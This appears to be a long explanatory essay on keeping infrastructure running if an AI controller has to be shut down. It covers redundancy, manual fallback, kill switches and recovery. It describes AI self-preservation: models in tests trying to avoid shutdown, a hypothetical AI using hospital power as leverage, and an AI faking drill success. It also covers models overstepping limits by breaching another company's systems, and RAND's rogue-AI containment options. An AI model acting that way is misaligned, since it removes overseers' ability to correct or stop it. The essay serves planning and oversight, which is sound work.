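When engineers disconnect an AI controller, something or someone else has to run the service. Redundancy can provide a spare machine, a simpler program or another AI. In a manual fallback, trained people run the system by hand while its automation is off or distrusted.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a waterworks has two pumps, either of which can fill the tower, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

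Backups often share something, such as a power supply or a design flaw, that can disable several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure. If two pumps each have a 0.01 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.0001. But if a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause, there is a 0.001 chance that a shared cause stops both pumps, and each has a 0.009 chance of failing from a separate cause. The chance of losing both is then about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is eleven times higher. A third pump barely helps, because the shared cause stops that one too.

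| Pumps | Chance of losing all, if independent | If a tenth of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

A less reliable pump may be the better backup against a hostile AI that can stop every electric pump at once. Suppose a town could buy either a second electric pump, which fails one time in 100, or a diesel pump that someone has to start by hand, which fails one time in 20. The electric pump is the better backup for ordinary breakdowns, but if a hostile AI controls everything electric, only the diesel pump is of use, and it still works 95% of the time.

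### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to make software redundant too. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

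Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Researchers ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and on two cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

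Students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

The experiment covered one problem, the programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming that the programs fail independently.

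AI systems that write programs have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 working programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

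When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. But at least one group in twenty failed exactly 419 times, which suggests that the same mistake was the majority answer in those groups.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming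 language or the wording of the request.

Testing cannot show that two programs fail independently when they are used in systems that must almost never fail, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs failed together once in a billion hours, a tester with one computer would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see it happen. With a thousand computers, the average wait would still be more than a century.

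### One AI as a backup for another

AIs from different developers can make the same mistakes, which a power company might not expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice among the wrong answers. One model from Google and one from another company, Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers found no public sign of a connection between them.

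More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading a backup may therefore make it more accurate but less independent of the main controller. Shared errors also make an AI worse at checking another AI's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

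Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a majority vote among 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

In other subjects, models' failures overlap only partly. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of practical calculations, found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models' results, where 1 would mean that both models always succeeded and failed together. Combining models should help more with such tasks.

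Owners can also measure how different two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared answers from 38 models in pairs using a compression program, which can shorten two texts more when they contain the same patterns. They then looked at the models' mistakes in ten unrelated tests. Among the most similar pairs, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 above chance, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Among the most different pairs, it was still 0.086 above chance, so choosing a backup in this way could roughly halve the excess. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating such measurements whenever a developer updates a model.

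Different models will still share any mistake in their instructions. If engineers tell two AIs to keep the water in a tower at four metres when a coming heatwave requires five, both will keep it at four, and their agreement won't show that the level is right. Disagreement is more informative. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs' results differed.

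All of these studies counted accidental mistakes. Two AIs might make very different mistakes in exams and still act together against people, for example because one had taken over the computers that ran the other. None of the studies shows that a second AI would oppose a hostile one.

A second AI is most useful when the first is merely unavailable. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises organisations to arrange alternative models so that they don't depend on one provider. If people distrust the controller, a program simple enough to check completely would be a better backup. A waterworks could keep one that starts the pump when the water level falls to 3.6 metres and stops it at four. Bailey likewise argues in HSToday that AI should add to traditional controls rather than replace them.

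### How Ukrainian crews restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). In one control room, operators watched as the attackers moved the cursor and opened the breakers.

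The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the repair, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the US electricity industry body E-ISAC and the cybersecurity training institute SANS. They disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, wiped computers, and flooded one company's call centre with calls.

Field staff could still drive to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All the customers had power again within three to six hours. The companies were still running the substations manually more than two months later.

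The recovery depended on breakers that a person could operate on site, and on enough staff who knew how. The attackers had done little lasting damage to heavy equipment. The rest of the country's grid was still working, so crews could reconnect their areas without restarting a dead grid. E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack's effect on Ukraine's whole power system as low.

Recovering from larger failures would take far more people. If one crew can restore a substation in an hour, including the drive, ten crews can restore 50 substations in five hours, but a hundred crews would need 50 hours to restore 5,000. Prolonged manual operation would also take many people. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would require about 210 people working 40-hour weeks.

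SANS warned soon after the attack that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems in this way. An AI that ran the grid could also keep interfering after the crews set out, for example by sending them to the wrong substations. The companies would need radios, maps and work orders that the AI could not tamper with. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* recommends that companies set up backup communications, stock spare devices and rehearse cutting off remote access.

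### Pen and paper at Norsk Hydro

A ransomware attack on 19 March 2019 forced Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, to do much of its work on paper. The attack locked files on thousands of computers and affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, reports that executives wrote warning signs by hand and texted photographs of them to managers around the world. Local staff had copies printed and posted them on doors and in lifts.

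Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes how different sites coped:

- In Belgium, a sales manager happened to have printed a plant's entire order book a few hours before anyone discovered the attack. The plant built a complete manual system around it.
- In Germany, one site used lists of its 16,000 spare parts, which staff had printed months earlier as part of an emergency plan.
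- In the UK, staff drew plans with pencils and rulers, and took orders by fax and WhatsApp.
- In Denmark, the IT team bought a server and 25 PCs and wrote a new production system for four plants.

Retired employees who knew the old paper procedures volunteered to come back. A week after the attack, the worst-affected division, which makes shaped aluminium parts, was producing at 70–80% of its usual rate, according to Hydro (2019). The other divisions were running normally, though two needed more manual work than usual.

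Hydro did not pay the ransom and restored its data from backup servers. Its *Fourth quarter 2019* puts the cost of the attack at 650–750 million Norwegian kroner for the year, and Microsoft's account puts it at roughly $71 million. Both companies describe the recovery as a success, but by their own accounts the Belgian order book survived by luck, unlike the German lists, which existed because of a plan.

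Norsk Hydro also had advantages that a society dependent on AI might lack. Its staff could still use phones, WhatsApp and shops, because the attackers controlled only the company's network. If the attacker had been an AI that also ran payments and the mobile network, the Danish team might have been unable to buy its PCs. The retired employees could help because the company had worked on paper recently enough for them to remember how.

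### How skills fade

Airlines offer some of the best evidence on skills that people rarely use, because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read its instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

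Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found in 2016 that physical skills can fade too. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted the pilots' accuracy better than total flying experience did.

A substation crew might remember how to close a breaker but struggle to work out which breakers to close, and in what order, to avoid overloading a line. Drills that cover only the physical steps would miss this.

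In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported similar evidence from medicine. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious areas during colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that could become cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

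The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study does not prove it. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, which could have made the doctors tired or hurried. Even with the AI's help, doctors in the later period found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

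The two pilot studies are firmer evidence that practice matters, although neither measured the same people before and after automation. None of the research covers grid or water operators who have worked with AI for years, but it suggests that a company should not count someone as a backup just because they once did the job. Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

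### What the law requires

Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers. The version that state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in January 2025 would also have required any organisation that let an AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The organisation would also have needed a plan for continuing to operate without the AI, and would have had to review and test that plan every year.

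Neither duty became law. The Montana Legislature's records show that Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown requirement with a risk management policy. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

The enacted section, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires an organisation to write a "reasonable" policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The organisation may write the policy after deploying the AI, and a plan it has prepared under federal rules meets the requirement. The section does not require the organisation to test anything or to be able to run the facility without the AI.

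The law also covers fewer systems than the original bill. The code's *Definitions* (2025) limits the law to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but does not define that term. It also excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", and a company could argue that running pumps is such a task.

The amendment may also have made later rules harder to defend. The original bill named the ability to return infrastructure to human control as a compelling reason for restricting computing. The final act names only the writing of a risk management policy, although it still allows other restrictions necessary to protect the public.

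Other states may copy the weaker version. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports that Montana's act is nearly identical to a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council drafted for states to adopt. An Ohio House committee has approved the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which would also require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure.

Some rules that do not mention AI impose stronger duties. North American reliability standards require the main grid operators to have a backup for their control centre, be able to switch to it within about two hours, and test it every year. The backup protects them against a fire, but not against a fault in an AI that runs in both centres. In the EU, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires essential services to plan for backups and disaster recovery, and the AI Act lists backup plans among the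 ways to make a high-risk system robust. Neither law expressly requires operators to be able to run the service by hand.

### Paying for idle backups

Backups can be worth their cost even if a company rarely needs them. Suppose a water company could spend $1.5 million a year to keep a dozen trained people, some hand-started pumps and a set of paper maps ready, and that this would cut the cost of a long AI failure from $60 million to $10 million. The preparations would save $50 million per failure, so they would pay for themselves if such a failure happened more than once in about 33 years.

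The company might still decide against these preparations. If its customers bore four-fifths of the losses, the preparations would save it only $10 million per failure, so they would be profitable only if failures came more often than about once in seven years. Competition from rivals without these costs would discourage it further. Because most of the benefit goes to the public, there is a good case for requiring manual fallback by law.

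The same preparations would help after a storm, a cyberattack or an ordinary software fault, and staff could do maintenance between drills. An operator who is out of practice may cause an outage during a drill, so a company could begin with one district on a quiet day.

Companies can also keep a partial backup. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford a complete second or third version of their software, and that engineers would duplicate only the most critical functions. Similarly, a town that normally uses 300 litres of water per person a day might manage on 50 for drinking, cooking and basic washing, so its manual system would need only a sixth of the usual capacity.

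People cannot run some systems by hand, such as a grid that has to coordinate a million batteries and car chargers every second. To have a fallback, a company would have to keep part of the grid simple enough for people to run, and connect hospitals and waterworks to that part, before it redesigned the rest around the AI.

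## Whether the AI could be switched off

A power company can fall back on manual operation only if it can first stop the AI. A kill switch is a prepared means of quickly suspending or shutting down an AI system. A single switch is rarely enough, because a large AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, and many machines can run copies of them at the same time. People have to stop every copy that matters and prevent anyone, including the AI, from starting another.

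Switching off the AI is easiest when its developer hosts every copy and is willing to shut them down. It is harder when many other services rely on the model, harder still when copies run on machines that nobody has identified, and hardest when the AI works against the shutdown.

### A willing developer

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested the easiest case. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem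 or withdraw the models.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its notice apparently went out at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's outage log, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan report that both models were offline by 10 p.m.

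Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*). Anthropic's other models kept working.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

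A willing developer can therefore withdraw a popular model worldwide in an evening. But an AI that takes a million actions a day would have taken about 190,000 between the order's arrival and 10 p.m.

The suspension is weak evidence about whether an AI that has escaped control could be switched off. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and the models did nothing to resist. The government was worried about what people might do with the models rather than about the models acting on their own. No grid or waterworks is known to have depended on either model. Anthropic also kept the weights, which is why it could restore the service. If the danger had been a model acting on its own inside the company's computers, cutting off customers would not have stopped it.

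### A model inside other services

Even in June, Anthropic needed help from other companies, because some customers reached the models through cloud providers. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon Web Services said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Netlify, which hosts websites, had been passing its own customers' requests to Fable 5. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify reported the next morning that those requests were failing.

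Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, and each builds the model into a service that 50 organisations use. Up to 50,000 organisations depend on the model, but the developer knows only its 1,000 customers. One of the 50,000 might be a hospital whose booking software uses the model to sort referral letters. Its managers might not find out that they rely on the model until it was switched off and letters stopped reaching the right doctors.

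The developer can still stop the model, since every request passes through computers that it owns or rents. But nobody can predict what else would stop working. That uncertainty may make the developer hesitate, which would give a dangerous AI more time.

A partial shutdown can reduce this problem. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a Fable 5 request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before, but the rest of the service continues. A partial shutdown works when people know which ability is dangerous. If they distrust the whole model, an older one from the same developer may not be a safe substitute, because it could share the flaw.

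### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law requires developers to be able to shut their models down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would add that requirement for the largest ones. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026.

The bill applies to an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A waterworks that trained its own small controller would be exempt, and so would a company that kept a very powerful model entirely for its own use.

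Companies above both thresholds would have to be able to stop the model from running, end all users' access or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider a graduated scale of responses. For an AI that helped to run a grid, these might be:

1. slow it down, or give it less computing power
2. disable one ability, such as sending commands to substations
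3. move its work to a backup or an earlier version
4. suspend it
5. shut it down.

The department would also have to consider whether each measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. In an emergency, the homeland security secretary could order a company to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The news agency Anadolu notes that officials would have no shutdown button of their own and no access to the developer's servers. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, and warn users where practicable.

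The secretary could give such an order only after deciding that one of four things had happened:

- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

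Only the third of these requires serious harm, so the secretary could act early if someone noticed the others in time. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $20 million in about three and a half hours, so the threat of a court order might matter more to it than the fine.

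None of the four triggers applies to conduct during structured testing. This matters because two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Anadolu calls the breach the bill's immediate catalyst, but the text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The breach probably had more to do with the attention the bill received than with its contents.

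*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the breach and the June suspension, but it is unclear whether either event would have justified an emergency order. The breach began inside a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. In June, the concern was that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which is not one of the four triggers.

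The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed kill switches among the leading proposals in Congress, but found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law.

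### Copies on unmapped machines

Ordering a developer to shut down an AI cannot stop copies on other people's computers. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Thieves might steal the weights of other models, or an AI might copy itself.

Finding nearly all the copies may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. On average they would miss ten, and if they find each copy independently, their chance of finding all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the ten remaining copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week.

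The need for hardware would slow the AI's growth. The largest models need groups of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and must be bought or rented. Investigators could start with the data centres that have enough of these chips and ask each owner what was running. A smaller version of the AI could hide on ordinary machines, but would probably be less capable. The search would be quicker if governments already had a register of large computing sites, and slower if some governments refused to cooperate.

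### RAND's three last resorts

In a 2025 analysis for RAND, Vermeer asks what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considers three measures that could have worldwide reach and that one country might be able to use quickly by itself.

The most destructive way to try to switch off the AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may be better protected than most people's electronics.

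One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, which is 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Vermeer says the plan makes sense only if four assumptions hold:

- The pulses would damage enough of the equipment that the AI needs, which nobody can know without trying it.
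- The country has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly for a worldwide attack.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it has few central points from which to do so. Vermeer examines three approaches. In the first, the companies that run the main long-distance networks would stop announcing routes for data. This would work only if the United States controlled nearly all of these companies at once, though most are probably based elsewhere, and if the AI could not find routes through smaller networks.

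The second approach is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. After a shutdown, stored copies of the addresses would keep most names working for about a day. More importantly, the system exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

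The third approach is to disconnect internet cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. All three approaches would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to coordinate.

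Vermeer's last option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would need advanced hacking abilities and would have to keep up as the rogue AI adapted.

The hunter AI would also have to stay under human control, but Vermeer suspects that the limits needed to keep it obedient could make it too weak to win. Digital vermin raise a similar problem, because people would want to be able to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find their kill switch and use it first. The hunter would have one advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power piece by piece.

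Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He finds AI tools more promising than the others, but highly speculative. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that depended on cooperation between countries, so his conclusion does not mean that a spreading AI would be unstoppable. He expects that governments could use such measures better if they had planned together beforehand. His analysis is mainly an argument against waiting until only the drastic options are left.

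### An AI that works against shutdown

An AI with a goal could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it will usually achieve less of its goal while it is off. In controlled tests in 2025 and 2026, some advanced models tried to avoid being shut down.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed when an AI would accept a switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an AI wants what the town's engineer wants, and is considering whether to open a dam gate. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would do 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. The AI can:

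- open the gate, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- do nothing, for a value of 0
- propose opening the gate and let the engineer switch it off. If the engineer knows which case it is and stops only the harmful one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The AI does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the engineer knows something that it does not. If the AI were certain it was right, it would gain nothing from letting the engineer decide whether to switch it off.

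The result also depends on the engineer's judgement. If the engineer makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 it equals 2, the same as opening the gate without asking. An AI that expected more mistakes than that would do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the switch. This is worrying for people who cannot follow an AI's decisions, because the AI might expect them to be wrong often. The argument for leaving the switch in place also does not apply to an AI whose goals differ from the engineer's.

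People need a switch that the AI cannot control, just as a trading firm's kill function is outside the control of the program it stops. A manual breaker at the data centre meets this condition, as long as the AI has no copy elsewhere and does not control the building's doors.

Engineers could also reverse the switch, as Westinghouse did with the train brake, so that the AI runs only while people keep renewing its permission. Suppose hardware in the data centre cuts the power unless three of five guardians renew the permission every hour. An AI that cut the guardians' communications would then shut itself down. But if the guardians accidentally failed to renew once in 10,000 hours, the AI would stop needlessly almost once a year. The arrangement is practical only if the town can manage without the AI for a while.

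Even a switch outside the AI's reach is useless if nobody dares to use it. An AI that ran the hospitals' power supply could threaten to cut the power, or make sure people knew what shutting down the AI would do.

### Whether the shutdown would be the disaster

Theodore Kaczynski argued that turning off machines people depend on would amount to suicide, and his objection applies to kill switches too. Companies have a milder version of this worry. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act raises concerns that it could disrupt businesses that use the models.

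The strength of the objection depends on which services can run without the AI. Suppose engineers suspect that a region's controller is hostile. If they are right, it will do $10 billion of damage unless they shut it down for three days. With no manual fallback, the shutdown costs $500 million a day, or $1.5 billion in all, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is hostile exceeds 15%. With a good fallback, the shutdown costs $20 million a day, or $60 million in all, and is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.6%.

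Preparing to run services without the AI also makes people more willing to switch it off. Early evidence of hostility is likely to be weak, such as one unexplained network connection. A region with a fallback could switch the AI off on that evidence, but a region without one would have to wait for better evidence, which a capable AI might never provide.

Services differ in how long they can go without the AI. A town with a full water tower has several hours to start its pumps by hand. A hospital with a generator and enough fuel may have days. A grid that coordinates a million batteries every second may have no time at all. Operators could shut the AI out of the water system and the hospital first, then divide the grid into parts that people could run before shutting the AI out of that too.

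The objection to a shutdown is strongest where nobody has kept the ability to run the infrastructure without the AI. A shutdown there could kill people within hours, and an official might reasonably refuse to order it. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to change this, because it requires the government to consider switching to a backup, among other measures, but does not require the hospitals and utilities that use an AI to have one.

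The June suspension caused no reported disaster, but it alarmed foreign governments. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Washington's ability to switch off an AI helps protect a French hospital if the AI goes rogue, but it also creates a new way for the hospital to lose a service.

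### Misuse and false assurance

Some critics expect governments to use kill switches for the wrong reasons. The June order came during a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the administration over military uses of Anthropic's models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the order was connected to the dispute. The government used export law for the order, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls said no such review was needed.

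Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government had shown it was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove America's best models from foreign use. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. That would be seriously harmful, since officials need to hear about problems early.

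The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on export law in some ways, because an order would have to be proportionate and the secretary would have to report it to Congress. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. However, the fourth trigger is very broad, because an AI that pursues an unintended goal could be anything from a hostile grid controller to a chatbot that misunderstands its task. An appeal also does not suspend an order, so a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled that the secretary was wrong.

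A criminal or a foreign state might also get hold of the switch. If half of a country's hospitals used one model, whoever could shut it down could disrupt all of them at once. Requiring several guardians to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk but cause some delay.

Other critics worry that a kill switch would make people feel safer than they are. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a similar threshold.

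People might hand an AI more authority because they believe they can always switch it off. Drills would test part of that belief. If a developer withdrew its model for one announced hour a year, hospitals and utilities would learn which of their services could not run without it. But a hostile AI could let every drill succeed and resist only the real shutdown.

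## Whether society could recover afterwards

After stopping the AI, people would still have to restore the services it ran by restarting power stations and rebuilding computers, while keeping everyone fed and the AI locked out. Past blackouts and cyberattacks offer some evidence of how long this would take.

### Removing the threat before restoring service

In Gruetzemacher's framework, recovery comes last, after people have contained the AI and removed the threat. The order matters because containment may leave the AI intact. Suppose officials shut down a region's networks while dormant copies of the AI remain on home computers. The copies can do little while the networks are down, but if officials restore the networks after a week because hospitals need them, the AI can spread again. The region will have used up a week's fuel and medicine without removing the threat, and the AI may have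 learned from its first failure.

Delaying reconnection is also expensive. Suppose the shutdown costs $1 billion a day, and investigators think there is a 20% chance that a copy of the AI survives. Ten more days of searching would lower that to 5%. If a copy did survive, it would cause a second incident costing $50 billion. The search would cost $10 billion and reduce the expected loss by $7.5 billion (0.15 × 50), so officials would do better to reconnect now. If good preparation had halved the daily cost of the shutdown, the search would cost only $5 billion, and they should continue it.

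Officials could also restore services in stages, for example by turning the power back on while leaving the data networks off. Replacing the networks and computers entirely would be even safer, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage was close to threatening human survival.

Service can return sooner after an accident than after an attack. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, and engineers can reset them once they have found the cause, starting the system in a restricted "safe mode". A hostile AI calls for planned escalation, and each measure stays in force until officials have checked that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

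| Class | After an accident | Against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little disruption | Automatic kill switches; checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1: some infrastructure restricted | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks | Cutting networks; denying the AI computing power |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Several countries disconnecting at once | Shutting down power and factories |

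Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers rarely suit class 2, because a false alarm could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The framework leaves out how officials would detect an incident and tell whether it was an accident or an attack, which they need to know to choose the right column of the table.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

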